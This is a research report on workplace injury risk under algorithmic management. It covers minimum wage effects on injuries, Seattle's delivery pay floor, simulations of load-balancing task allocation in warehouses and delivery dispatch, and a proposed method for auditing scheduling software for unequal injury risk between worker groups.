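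The full model, set out in the 2024 version of *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries*, does this for hundreds of occupations in 28 areas:

log(injury rate) = *β* × (rise in minimum wage × share of workers near the minimum) + job-and-area effect + area-and-year effect + job-and-year effect.

In the 2026 version, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised the injury rate by 7.2% in jobs where everyone was near the minimum, meaning they earned less than 1.3 times the local minimum wage.

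The Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026) reports a 4% rise in injuries among low-wage workers, which is consistent with this. About 59% of people in a typical low-wage job were near the minimum wage, and 59% of 7.2% is about 4%. About 4.4% of low-wage workers had an injury claim each year, so the rise adds roughly two injuries per 1,000 workers. Injuries changed little in better-paid occupations. In the terms used for warehouses, this is both a level effect and a distribution effect, because injuries rose and the extra ones fell on the lowest paid.

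The estimated size of the increase is not very stable. The 2024 version put it at 11% in fully exposed jobs, about one and a half times the newer figure. The finding that injuries increased is more secure. Future increases in the minimum wage did not predict current injuries, which they might have if cities tended to raise wages when work was already becoming more dangerous. Davies and colleagues also cite two other US studies, based on employers' records and a national survey, that found more injuries after states raised their minimum wages.

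#### Faster work as the explanation

Employers who have to pay more per hour may try to get more work out of each hour by raising targets or understaffing shifts. Workers may also push themselves harder because they have more to lose if they are fired. Davies and colleagues looked for signs of this in conditions caused by repeated physical effort, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, which a faster pace should affect most. In the 2024 version, these conditions rose by 21%, compared with 11% for all injuries.

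This is good circumstantial evidence, but the data contain no measure of the pace of work, such as targets, line speeds or items per hour. Employers might also have saved money on training, maintenance or protective equipment. Quaadgras notes in *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries*, a summary published by MIT's business school, that the data cannot isolate this explanation. Poor equipment could also cause some repetitive injuries, for example if a trolley with a bad wheel strains the same shoulder every day.

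Changes in reporting could produce the same pattern, since strains are especially likely to go unreported. Workers with a little more money might feel more able to file a claim, or they might value the job more and report fewer injuries, in which case the true effect would be larger. The researchers think reporting is unlikely to explain the result, because it held up when they restricted the data in various ways. Compensation claims also include more injuries than employers' logs do. In 2018, California's claims data contained about 40% more injuries than employers reported to OSHA.

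The injury rate is claims per person employed, not per hour worked. If employers cut hours after a wage rise, each worker would have had less time to get hurt, and the increase per hour would be greater than 4%. Higher pay also tends to reduce turnover, which should mean fewer inexperienced workers and fewer injuries. The 4% estimate is the net result of such effects, which partly offset one another.

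The study does not identify which employers used algorithmic management. Software could help a company speed up work, since a warehouse that times every scan can quickly raise its targets. But restaurants and cleaning firms, where much of the increase occurred, can speed up work without software by scheduling one fewer person. Researchers could test the role of software by comparing how injuries respond to the same wage rise in warehouses with and without automatic targets.

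Davies and colleagues estimate that the extra injuries after a minimum wage increase cancel out 19% of the benefit of higher pay, so workers are still better off on average. That average includes many people who got a raise and were not hurt, and a few who got a raise but were injured.

### Seattle's pay floor for deliveries

Delivery platforms can't respond to higher pay in quite the same way, because couriers choose when to log on. In January 2024, Seattle began requiring platforms to pay at least $0.44 per minute and $0.74 per mile of a delivery, or $5 if that was more. Tips don't count towards the minimum.

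In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) used records from Gridwise, an app that tracks drivers' trips and earnings across platforms. They compared people who had delivered in Seattle before the law with people who had delivered elsewhere in Washington State. Among drivers who had been completing more than about 20 deliveries a month, average pay per delivery rose by $3.56, from $10.37, even though tips fell. But these drivers completed 26% fewer deliveries, and after the first month their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law.

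The likely reason is that higher pay attracted new drivers while customers ordered less. Established drivers waited about five minutes longer between deliveries, roughly doubling the usual wait, and travelled 0.25 to 0.3 miles further from one drop-off to the next pickup. Their total hours did not clearly change. Drivers who had delivered only occasionally before the law did not make significantly fewer deliveries.

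The city disputes that the law failed. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses the platforms' records on 92,801 workers and reports that weekly deliveries grew 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Both periods came after the law took effect, so the growth does not rule out an earlier drop. The city told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the Gridwise sample overrepresents heavy users. That criticism is fair for measuring how the average driver fared, but less so here, because heavy users are more likely to depend on the work.

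Neither the city's report nor the Gridwise study measured injuries, and it isn't clear whether they would have risen or fallen. Longer trips between deliveries add exposure to traffic, but drivers also made fewer deliveries, so their total driving may well have fallen. Established drivers averaged 106 deliveries a month before the law, so a 26% drop leaves about 78. An extra 0.3 miles before each of these adds about 23 miles a month. If a typical delivery covers three miles, the 28 fewer deliveries save about 84 miles. This calculation leaves out any driving that drivers may do while they wait.

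The pay formula could also give drivers less reason to rush than ordinary piece pay does. A three-mile, 20-minute delivery pays at least $11.02. If heavy traffic stretches it to 25 minutes, the minimum rises to $13.22, and the platform must later make up any shortfall. Hurrying is also less useful when the next order may be 12 minutes away. A driver could therefore slow down in the rain without losing much pay, though ratings and delivery deadlines might still discourage it.

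Other changes may have increased injuries. Within three months of the law taking effect, drivers who joined after it were making most of Seattle's deliveries in the Gridwise data, while elsewhere in the state established drivers still made twice as many as newcomers. If inexperience is as dangerous in delivery as it seems to be in warehouses, the city's injury rate could have risen without any individual driver taking more risks.

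Longer waits also mean that drivers lose more time when they refuse a job. A driver who turned down an icy hill before the law might have waited another six or seven minutes for the next offer, and afterwards 12 or 13. But the law also bars platforms from penalising drivers who refuse offers; An and colleagues describe such penalties as typical of delivery apps. Seattle introduced higher pay and the right to refuse on the same day, so if someone later finds that crashes fell, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

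Drivers whose monthly income did not change still have the same rent to pay, so they probably need to accept any trip offered about as much as before. If the city is right that many drivers earned more, some could afford to stay home in bad weather. To find out, researchers would have to link crash or hospital records to individual drivers' trips and hours, and analyze occasional drivers separately from those who depend on the work for their living.

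Chinese platforms' removal of fines for late deliveries could test the effect of time pressure more directly than Seattle's law. A fine gives a courier a reason to run a red light to deliver an order on time, and removing it need not change how many orders there are or who delivers them. Researchers could compare crashes per hour ridden before and after the change, in similar weather, with the same figures for platforms or cities that kept the fines. They would also have to check that the platform had not replaced the fine with a lower score for lateness, which could cost the courier just as much in lost orders.

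## Experiments and simulations of safer task allocation

Simulations let researchers test allocation rules that no company uses yet, including rules that take danger into account, instead of waiting for someone else to introduce a new law or rota. The results so far suggest that software could share heavy work much more evenly with little loss of output, but nobody seems to have shown that this prevents injuries.

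### The Danish Ergorithm

The "Ergorithm" is an addition to the software that assigns pickers the next pallet to fill. It was designed by some of the researchers who had earlier worked on the Danish study of daily lifting loads, *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue* (Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues, 2024).

As Bláfoss and colleagues describe it, each pallet gets an ErgoScore from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 might mean light goods spread over a long distance, so the picker travels more and lifts less. A score above 0.5 might mean heavy goods close together. The software alternates low-scoring and high-scoring pallets to keep the average at 0.5.

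Suppose eight pallets are waiting, with scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, in that order. Two pickers work at the same speed and fill four each. The table compares taking the pallets in queue order with letting the software balance the scores.

| Turn | Picker 1, queue order | Picker 2, queue order | Picker 1, balanced | Picker 2, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
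| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In queue order, picker 1 happens to get every heavy pallet. With balancing, both pickers average 0.5 and neither has two heavy pallets in a row, which gives their backs some time to recover. Balancing doesn't reduce the total lifting, since the scores still add up to 4.0. The software also has to take the pallets scoring 0.9 and 0.1 out of turn, which works only if the lorries for the other pallets can wait.

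The group simulated the Ergorithm under various conditions, such as busy days and staff shortages. Workers' average scores were closer to 0.5 than with current software, and their daily kilograms varied less, without a loss of productivity. The software is designed to bring scores to 0.5, so that result is unsurprising. The result for kilograms is more informative because the score also depends on distance. But these results are preliminary, and the group has not said how much the differences shrank. The productivity result also depends on simulated pickers taking as long over each pallet as the model predicts, whereas real pickers get tired and respond to targets.

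Warehouse workers in the group's focus interviews liked the idea but worried about meeting their productivity targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good, because they were thinking about targets and the researchers were thinking about physical strain. If the target is boxes per hour, a light pallet that involves a lot of travelling could put little strain on a picker's back but lower their hourly count. A warehouse could address this by setting a separate time allowance for each pallet.

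The project was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to NFA. No field trial seems to have followed the simulations. A warehouse could run one by using the Ergorithm every other week and comparing kilograms lifted, back pain and boxes per hour in the weeks with and without it.

The Ergorithm could still leave temps with more lifting. If a temp works 12 hours and a permanent colleague works eight, both can average 0.5 even though the temp lifts about 50% more. The project also aims to account for what people lifted on previous days. That should help regular staff, but if a temp spent Monday lifting boxes for another company, the software would have no record of it on Tuesday. It might then treat the temp as well rested and assign heavier pallets.

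### Balancing loads in Portugal

In *Enhancing Human–System Interaction in Order Picking Through Ergonomics-Based Decision Support*, Gaboleiro, Nunes and Gomes (2026) studied a Portuguese food retailer with three warehouses and 251 pickers, who receive instructions by voice. Between 2017 and 2024, 519 of the 1,092 people in its logistics operation had a period of limited work capacity, most often because of lower back problems.

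The company gives the next task to whoever is free, without considering how much they have already lifted. It also pays a bonus for handling more boxes per hour. A picker who hurries to earn the bonus is therefore free sooner and gets more to lift. Among 18 pickers followed for a week, average daily loads ranged from 2,660 to 13,770 kg. This range overstates the effect of the allocation rule, because the two extremes came from different warehouses and the researchers deliberately chose slow, medium and fast pickers.

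Their alternative works in two steps:

1. Assign as many tasks as possible, with each picker's tasks fitting into 450 minutes.
2. Without reducing that number, minimise (largest load − smallest load), where a picker's load is the total weight of their tasks.

This order puts output first, so the software can share the lifting only in ways that leave the number of completed tasks unchanged. The researchers tested the model with ten pickers and 122 computer-generated tasks based on the company's data. The pickers had time for 111 of the tasks. Pickers' loads averaged 5,738 kg and differed by at most 22 kg, although some pickers had nine tasks and others 13.

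Somebody would still have to do the other 11 tasks. Because the first step maximises the number of tasks, it favours quick ones, so the leftovers are probably among the slowest. If the company called in a temp to do them, the calculation would not include that temp's load. The model also assumes that all pickers are equally fast. In practice, equal loads could mean that slow pickers work longer, or that fast ones stop early and lose some of their bonus.

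### Shorter waits at restaurants

*Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (Weng and Yu, 2021) is an early formal proposal for dispatch that protects couriers. Weng and Yu focused on the time couriers spend waiting for food, because a courier who leaves the restaurant late may speed to make up for it.

In their model, orders reach a restaurant at random, on average one per unit of time. The kitchen cooks them one at a time at an average rate of *μ*. The platform sends riders at a rate of *λ*, but stops when *d* riders are already waiting. It chooses *λ* and *d* to

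minimise E[*Tᵣ*], subject to E[*Tₒ*] ≤ 1/(*μ* − 1) + *T*\*.

Here E[*Tᵣ*] is the average time a rider waits at the restaurant, and E[*Tₒ*] is the average time from an order's arrival there until a rider collects it. An order spends an average of 1/(*μ* − 1) in the kitchen, including the queue, and *T*\* is the extra delay that customers will accept. In words, the platform keeps riders waiting as little as possible without making customers wait longer than they will tolerate.

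If the restaurant doesn't tell the platform how many meals are ready, and *ρ* stands for 1/*λ*, the averages are

extra wait for customers = *ρ*^(*d*+1) / (1 − *ρ*)

wait for riders = *d* − (*ρ* − *ρ*^(*d*+1)) / (1 − *ρ*).

Suppose an order comes in every ten minutes on average and the platform sends riders at 1.5 times that rate. The formulas then give these waits:

| Most riders allowed to wait | Extra wait for customers | Wait for riders |
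|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 8.9 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 3 | 5.9 minutes | 15.9 minutes |

If customers accept ten extra minutes, the platform should allow two riders to wait, since allowing only one would make customers wait longer than that. It can then dispatch riders slightly less often until customers wait exactly ten minutes, which cuts the riders' wait to about 8.5 minutes. Weng and Yu prove that this procedure is optimal within their model. In their own numerical example, riders waited a quarter as long with a good dispatch rate as with a bad one, under the same limit on customers' waiting.

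They also prove that, with a given supply of riders, the platform can't bring both waits close to zero. The trade-off is easier with more riders, more patient customers or information from restaurants. In one simulation, customers' average wait halved when the restaurant shared how many meals were ready, and riders waited no longer.

The model contains no roads, speeds or crashes, so the safety benefit rests on the assumption that riders who wait less will speed less. A platform could instead use the saved minutes to promise faster delivery, or riders paid per delivery could use them to fit in another order. The model also minimises an average, so the same few riders could still get the slowest restaurants.

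### Crash risk and delivery deadlines

A newer model includes the crash risk directly. In *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues assume that

incident risk = 1 − (safe speed × delivery time) / distance,

with no risk if the driver has enough time to travel at the safe speed. At a safe speed of 15 km/h, a three-kilometre delivery takes 12 minutes. If the driver does it in nine, the formula gives a risk of 25%. Real crash risks are far lower, so the formula is useful for comparing policies but not for predicting injuries.

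In a version of the model where the platform sets customers' fees and drivers' pay separately, raising the government's penalty on the platform for each incident always reduces the risk, but raising the penalty on drivers can increase it. The platform has to pay drivers more to make up for the possible penalty, so it earns less from each completed delivery and has less to lose from an incident. For some orders, its best response is to promise a faster delivery, for which it can charge the customer more.

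This fits what happened in China, where traffic violations rose even though cities fined riders. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How to Reduce Food-Delivery Collisions*, most violations cost a rider no more than 50 yuan, while a late delivery or a complaint could cost up to 1,200 yuan. Penalising the platform also has drawbacks. Customers pay less for slower delivery, and if the penalty is too high, the platform stops serving some areas, so drivers lose work.

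Longer deadlines reduce the total risk but do not spread it more evenly among workers. *Balancing service quality and riders' welfare in on-demand delivery order dispatching*, by Cao, Qin and colleagues, proposes letting riders return an order to the platform when the restaurant is late with it, which is closer to a power to refuse. This protects the rider who returns the order, but the next rider gets an order that is already late. If the platform looks for the rider most likely to accept, the same person could get the late orders each time, like the worker in the earlier example who seldom declined. Extending the customer's deadline whenever a rider returns an order would avoid passing the time pressure to the next rider.

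### Limiting the largest burden

Researchers who study fairness in dispatch usually try to distribute something other than danger evenly. *LLM-ODDR* tries to even out drivers' incomes. Pursued alone, that goal could send more trips to a driver whose income is low because they turned down dangerous ones. *Design a Win-Win Strategy That Is Fair to Both Service Providers* (2024) considers workers who cannot reject tasks and balances how busy they are.

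Hosseini and Schierreich (2025), in *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, study a rule that limits the largest burden on any worker. For each possible way of dividing the orders, the rule looks at the worker with the highest cost. The minimax share is the lowest that this highest cost can be:

minimax share = min over all allocations *π* of (max over workers *i* of cost(*πᵢ*)),

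where *πᵢ* is the set of orders that worker *i* gets. An allocation is fair if nobody's cost exceeds the minimax share.

Cost here is half the length of the shortest round trip from the depot that covers all of a worker's orders, so an order on the way to another adds nothing. This is why minimising the total distance can be so unfair. Giving every order to one worker always achieves the minimum, because nobody else has to travel the same roads.

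In an invented example, two riders share four orders. Two orders are on the north road, 3 km and 6 km from the depot, one is 4 km away on the east road, and one is 2 km away on the west road. The east road is unlit and five times as dangerous per kilometre as the others. If each kilometre on the other roads counts as one point of danger, the east order counts as 20 points.

| Allocation | Distance, rider 1 | Distance, rider 2 | Danger, rider 1 | Danger, rider 2 |
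|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider 1 does everything | 12 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Smallest maximum distance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| Smallest maximum danger | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Dividing the distance equally leaves one rider with nearly four times as much danger as the other. Dividing the danger instead needs no new mathematics, because Hosseini and Schierreich already allow each stretch of road to have its own weight. But this reduces the larger share only from 22 points to 20, since the trip down the east road can't be split. If the riders took turns, each would have 28 points after two nights, but the software would have to record who went east the night before.

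Some of the model's assumptions also suit distance better than danger. A second delivery on the same road may add no kilometres but still require climbing another icy staircase. The model assigns every worker the same burden for the same orders, although a road can be much more dangerous on a bicycle than in a car. The rule also doesn't control how the rest of the burden is divided. With a third rider, an allocation of 20, 8 and 0 points would count as fair because nobody exceeds 20.

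Finding the best division can also take a lot of computing. When roads differ in length, the problem is hard in general even for two workers, though it becomes manageable with few orders or few junctions. A platform that reassigns orders every few seconds would probably use an approximate answer.

The theory is meant mainly for settings where workers aren't paid per task, such as charities or postal services whose workers earn fixed salaries. Couriers paid per delivery might object to a fairer division of danger if it meant fewer orders for them.

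### Riders under time pressure

Laboratory studies can measure how riders respond to deadlines without putting them in traffic. In *Measuring workload of food delivery riders under algorithmic management*, 20 participants spent an hour making simulated deliveries under time pressure. They used a rider app built for the experiment, rode through interactive videos, and carried weighted loads by stairs or lift.

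The researchers measured physical effort by heart rate reserve, which is how far a person's heart rate has risen from its resting level towards its maximum. For someone with a resting rate of 60 and a maximum of 190, a rate of 125 is 50%. This measure clearly distinguished the stages of a delivery. Participants reported mental strain on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Time pressure, mental demand and effort contributed most to their scores. Participants' delivery and riding performance moderately explained both kinds of workload.

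The study shows that a laboratory can measure the strain of delivery work, but not that the strain causes crashes. All 20 participants worked under time pressure, so the results can't show how much a longer deadline would help. A follow-up could give the same people the same orders with tight and generous deadlines, in random order, and count how often they run red lights in the video.

Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*, asked 202 riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen to choose between a short hypothetical route and the platform's longer but safer one. The short route took 8 to 15 minutes. The platform's route took 18 to 25 minutes but had a 20–80% lower chance of a crash or near miss, and in some questions it came with a bonus of €0.50 to €1.50. Both the safety information and the bonus made riders more willing to take the longer route.

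These riders were paid by the hour and faced no strict penalties for lateness, so they lost little pay by taking a longer route. A courier who earns €12 an hour from piece rates loses €2 by riding for ten more minutes, which is more than the largest bonus. With the same app, employed riders might therefore take the safer route while self-employed riders stay on the dangerous one. Riders may also choose more cautiously in a questionnaire than when delivering hot food.

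### Unequal bodies and unmeasured danger

Dividing work equally can put some workers at more risk than others. Suppose one picker can lift 8,000 kg a day without much risk and another can lift 4,000 kg. If they share 9,000 kg equally, each lifts 4,500 kg, well within the first picker's limit but over the second's. Dividing the total into 6,000 and 3,000 kg would put each at 75% of their limit.

*Distribution of physical workload with an ergonomic order assignment* (Wings, Foot and colleagues, 2024) estimates the workload separately for each combination of worker and order. A follow-up, *System design criteria for an ergonomic order assignment in picker-to-parts warehouses* (Wings and Kretschmer, 2025), sets out what a warehouse would need to use such a system.

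But a company can use individual limits only if it knows them. If a temp hides a bad shoulder, the software will assign them a full share of the heavy pallets. If the temp discloses it, the lower limit could mean a smaller bonus or fewer shifts. A company could reduce this problem by letting workers ask for lighter tasks without giving a medical reason, and by keeping those requests from whoever decides on shifts.

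Consulting workers might help to settle such rules. OECD's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an experiment in three German manufacturing firms, where workers, managers and works councils discussed a simulated system. They agreed on designs they thought would improve job quality and preserve the productivity gains. It is unclear whether temps would have much influence in such talks.

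Software also can't divide a hazard evenly among workers if it doesn't measure that hazard. The weight a worker lifts is easy to log, but it doesn't show how high the worker has to lift. *The Importance of Lifting Height and Load Mass for Muscular Workload*, a study of supermarket stocking, notes that handling goods at a height often means working with the arms above the shoulders. Two pickers who lift the same total weight could be under very different strain if one is always assigned the top shelves.

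Road danger is harder still to measure. If a street sees 2,000 deliveries a year and one delivery in 50,000 ends in a crash, a platform would expect one crash there every 25 years, so it would have to estimate the danger from near misses, sudden braking, traffic and lighting. Kavta and colleagues combined crashes with near misses partly for this reason, and they did not try to calculate the percentages for real streets. If the estimate is wrong, the software will distribute deliveries according to the wrong level of danger.

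### Sharing and the total

The effect of sharing dangerous work on the total number of injuries depends on how risk rises with exposure. Suppose one courier rides six hours at night and another rides two. They then switch to four hours each. If every hour is equally risky, the expected number of injuries stays the same. If tiredness makes risk rise with the square of the hours, the expected number falls by a fifth, from 40 units (36 + 4) to 32 (16 + 16). As with the Danish pain scores, sharing can also increase the total if most of the risk comes at low exposure.

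How evenly lifting is spread also depends on which workers share it. At the British warehouse where agency workers did most of the picking, software could balance the load perfectly within each area and still leave agency workers lifting far more on average, for example if pickers lifted 6,000 kg a day and people in the other areas lifted 3,000 kg.

Even if a site divides the lifting perfectly among its workers, each of them can still have too much to lift. The ten simulated pickers in Portugal each lifted about 5,700 kg a day after their workloads were balanced. In the Danish cohort, that load would have put all of them in the heaviest category, which had the most back pain.

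## Auditing a scheduling system for unequal injury risk

A company that wants to share dangerous work more fairly first has to find out how its software shares it now. Nobody seems to have published an audit that tests a scheduling system for unequal injury risk. *Humanising the algorithm*, an Australian report on delivery riders, recommends independent audits and proposes further research to develop a "world-first" audit framework focused on safety. The methods such an audit needs are not new, though, and an auditor could combine them in six steps:

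1. Choose the groups before looking at any results. In a warehouse, they could be permanent and agency staff. On a platform, they could be couriers who depend on it for most of their income and couriers who don't. Grouping couriers by how often they accept offers would be circular, because anyone who took every dangerous job would automatically land in the same group.
2. Rate the danger of each task and shift, from things like weight, lifting height, road conditions, time of day and hours of rest. The ratings should come from outside data or an earlier period, and the people who set them should not know which group does which task.
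3. Link each assignment to the person who got it, using a code that stays the same from week to week. The same code should lead to the person's contract and injuries.
4. Compare exposure, using the share of each group's hours that goes on dangerous work.
5. Compare injuries per hour worked, both overall and within each type of task.
6. Test whether the allocation rule explains the difference, by finding the decision at which the two groups begin to diverge.

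The third step may be the hardest to arrange in a warehouse, because the warehouse system records who lifted what, the agency holds the contract and the compensation claim, and the site keeps the injury log. Subcontracting adds another obstacle. Håkansta, Lind and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, interviewed workers and union staff in Sweden and found that subcontractors in transport did not own or control the systems that directed their workers, so an auditor with only the employer's permission might get no assignment data.

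### A worked example

In an invented warehouse, permanent staff have 6 injuries in 200,000 hours and agency staff have 6 in 100,000. Their injury rates are 6 and 12 per 100 full-time workers. The auditor then splits the hours and injuries by task. (The injuries are long-run averages, so some are fractions.)

| | Permanent staff | Agency staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on heavy tasks | 40,000 (20%) | 80,000 (80%) |
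| Hours on light tasks | 160,000 (80%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Injuries on heavy tasks | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Injuries on light tasks | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Injury rate on heavy tasks | 14 | 14 |
| Injury rate on light tasks | 4 | 4 |
| Overall injury rate | 6 | 12 |

To find out how much of the gap comes from the mix of tasks, the auditor keeps the agency staff's injury rate for each task but gives them the permanent staff's mix. Statisticians call this standardisation. The agency rate would be

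0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.

That is the same as the permanent rate, so the allocation of tasks accounts for the whole gap.

An auditor who adjusted for task would wrongly report no problem. Adjusting compares the two groups within heavy work and within light work, and their injury rates are the same in each, at 14 for heavy work and 4 for light work. A regression model that included task type would therefore give a ratio of 1.0 between the groups. This correctly shows that agency staff are not hurt more often when they do the same work, which is useful to check because a difference could point to poor training. But if the complaint is that agency staff get the worst tasks, adjusting for task removes the effect of that assignment from the comparison.

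Both problems may exist together. Suppose agency staff are also badly trained, and their injury rate on heavy tasks is 19 instead of 14. Their overall rate is then 16, which is 10 points above the permanent staff's rate. If agency staff had the permanent staff's mix of tasks, their rate would be 7, so the mix seems to explain 9 of the 10 points. But the auditor could equally give permanent staff the agency mix, which would raise their rate from 6 to 12, and then the mix seems to explain only 6 points. The two estimates differ by 3 points because agency staff both do more heavy work and get hurt more often while doing it, so those 3 points can't be attributed to either cause alone. An honest auditor would publish both estimates.

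The task categories also have to be narrow enough. If "heavy" covers both waist-high and overhead lifting, and agency staff get most of the overhead lifting, their injury rate on heavy tasks will be higher. The auditor might blame inexperience for a difference that comes from how the lifting was allocated.

Standardisation does not produce a workable rota, because somebody still has to do the 120,000 hours of heavy work. If agency staff spent only 20% of their time on it, permanent staff would have to spend 50%, and their injury rate would rise to 9. With an even split, everyone would spend 40% of their time on heavy work, and both groups would have a rate of 8. The warehouse would have 12 injuries in every case. A fairer allocation would therefore mean more injuries among permanent staff unless the company also made the heavy work safer.

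### Finding where the gap begins

The example shows that agency staff get hurt more because they do more heavy work, but the software may not be the reason they do it. An auditor can check by taking the recorded tasks and the people on shift, then reassigning the tasks under a different rule, such as random choice. If the agency share of hours on heavy tasks drops from 80% to 40%, the original rule was responsible. If it stays at 80% because managers book agency staff only into the area with the heavy goods, the booking is the cause.

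The replay has to keep some restrictions, and people may disagree about which ones. Only people with a forklift licence should drive forklifts, so a random rule must not give that job to anyone else. But if the company pays for licences only for permanent staff, the licence restriction is part of the reason agency staff do the manual lifting. An auditor could run the replay with and without that restriction.

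On a delivery platform, the auditor would compare the offers couriers receive with the offers they accept. If dangerous jobs make up the same share of offers to dependent couriers as to other couriers, but dependent couriers accept more of them, the gap in risk starts with which offers couriers accept. If the shares already differ, the gap starts with the software or with something it uses, such as the couriers' location.

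A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to different assignments. A picker assigned fewer heavy pallets might work faster and so receive more tasks. Alternating between a random and a learned rule would avoid this weakness, but the company would have to agree to the experiment.

### Errors in the data

If half the agency injuries in the example go unreported, the overall gap disappears from the log, and within each type of task, agency staff appear half as likely to get hurt as their colleagues. Heavy work also looks safer than it is, because the people who do most of it report only half their injuries. If one group does four times its colleagues' share of heavy lifting but has no more recorded injuries, an auditor should suspect that injuries are missing from the log and check it against compensation claims or an anonymous survey.

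A single site also often has too few injuries to reveal unequal risk. If both groups in the example had the same true risk, agency staff would suffer an average of four of the 12 injuries, because they work a third of the hours. They would suffer six or more by chance about 18% of the time. The auditor would need around 65 injuries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of risk, whereas the difference in the two groups' tasks would be obvious within weeks. A single site should therefore usually judge its allocation by each group's exposure to dangerous tasks, using danger ratings based on injuries at many sites. It should not treat a statistically insignificant difference in injuries as proof of fairness.

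When couriers use several apps at once, the same hours can be counted more than once. In its 2022 study, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found 219,787 accounts but estimated that they belonged to 122,104 people. The accounts had logged 20.21 million hours in three months, which fell to 17.16 million after the city removed overlapping time. An injury rate based on the larger figure would be 15% too low. If dependent couriers use several apps at once more often than others, their rate would be understated the most, which would hide part of the gap between them and other couriers.

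Injured workers may leave before the auditor counts them. In Seattle, 60.4% of delivery workers active in one quarter of 2024 were active in the next, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards. With so many people leaving for ordinary reasons, those who left because of a crash would be hard to identify. The city also collects data on deactivated accounts, according to its *Reporting Guide for Network Companies*, but these data may miss a courier who breaks a leg and stops logging in. The auditor should start with everyone who worked at the beginning of the period and try to contact those who stopped.

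Even a death can be hard to find in a platform's records. After Sebastian Galassi died during a delivery for Glovo, an employee disabled his account and had to choose a reason from a list. The list did not include death, so the employee chose "other", the company told Garante Privacy, the Italian regulator. An auditor searching the account records for fatal accidents would have missed his death.

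Records of declined offers are often missing. Without them, two couriers who each completed ten dangerous deliveries look the same, even if one was offered 12 and the other 60. New York's rules, in the version published by American Legal Publishing, require apps to record whether a courier accepted each offer, declined it or let it expire, along with the time and the coordinates of the proposed route. Seattle only requires companies to count accepted offers. An expired offer is hard to interpret, because the courier may have rejected it, missed it or been riding for another app.

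Some workers can refuse work before it is offered. New York couriers can limit the distance and route of their trips, according to *Rules Relating to Contracted Delivery Workers* (2025), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). A courier who rules out long trips will be offered few to decline, so an auditor needs those settings as well as the offers.

### Data that public bodies have obtained

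Public bodies have obtained the most useful data where they could compel companies to provide it. For its 2022 study, New York City subpoenaed trip records from the four apps that accounted for 99% of the city's app deliveries. The city could link these records to its survey, so it had both assignment and injury data for some workers. But it compared injury rates by vehicle, not by the kinds of trips the apps had offered.

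New York City now receives monthly data from delivery apps, and its *Uniform Reporting Guide for Third-Party Food Delivery Services and Third-Party Courier Services* (2024) sets out separate reports on workers, consumers and merchants. The city uses the data to check compliance with its minimum pay rules and to follow trends. DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) analyses tips and earnings but not injuries. The pay rules now also cover grocery apps, adding 26,000 workers. Because New York also has a rule on recording offers, it probably comes closest to having the records an audit would need, but it lacks a regular source of injury data.

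According to the Bridges Center's *Research Update*, Seattle can also legally demand both individual and aggregated data, and a researcher from a University of Washington labour centre helped city staff draft the requests. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Affirmative Records Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2024) lists 14 reports that companies must submit every quarter. These cover matters such as pay, working time, distance and cancelled offers, but not injuries.

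Most of Seattle's data are totals, averages and percentiles. These can show how far the busiest tenth of workers drove each week, but not whether they were the same people every week. The city acknowledges that aggregated data limit its ability to identify causes. To check data quality, it required the largest companies to submit individual records covering at least 10% of workers and 10% of offers over two weeks, but this is far too little to study injuries. If a company sampled workers and offers separately, the records would also include only about a tenth of any one worker's deliveries.

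A public body that has to rely on platforms' cooperation may not get the data it needs, as happened in France. ANSES, the health and safety agency, asked the platforms' trade association for data on ride times, distances and accidents, but the request was not followed up. ANSES also says that when platforms give data to the authorities, the data are hard to use because of their format. The agency had to rely mainly on published research and interviews. France's social security system could not supply the missing data, because self-employed riders do not have to join its scheme for work accidents.

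Other cities collect records that would be easier to link to crashes. Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report the driver's licence number and the vehicle's identification number for each trip. An auditor with access to police crash reports could in principle match them to these trips, even for drivers who worked for several companies.

### Data-protection cases in Italy

After Galassi's death, Italy's data-protection regulator went beyond requesting files and sent a specialist unit of the financial police to the offices of Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. Employees there opened the live platform while the officers watched.

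Garante Privacy's account of the inspections suggests that Glovo held most of what an audit requires. The system linked each courier to a vehicle, to the orders they had taken and, from October 2018, to the routes they had ridden. It kept the records of couriers whose accounts had been closed since 2016. When a courier had an accident that involved INAIL, Italy's public insurer for work injuries, the company also collected the circumstances and the prognosis. An auditor could have used these records to compare night kilometres and accidents between couriers who worked long hours and those who worked few, although the company may not have known about every accident.

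The inspections also showed that such records are easy to misread. Glovo counted 53,861 blocked accounts in Italy in 2022, but when it replied in December, only 36,545 couriers had made a delivery that year. The blocked accounts must have included inactive couriers or repeated blocks. Glovo could block couriers for an expired document, for holding too much cash or after an accident, so an auditor who treated every block as a punishment would overestimate how often the company punished people.

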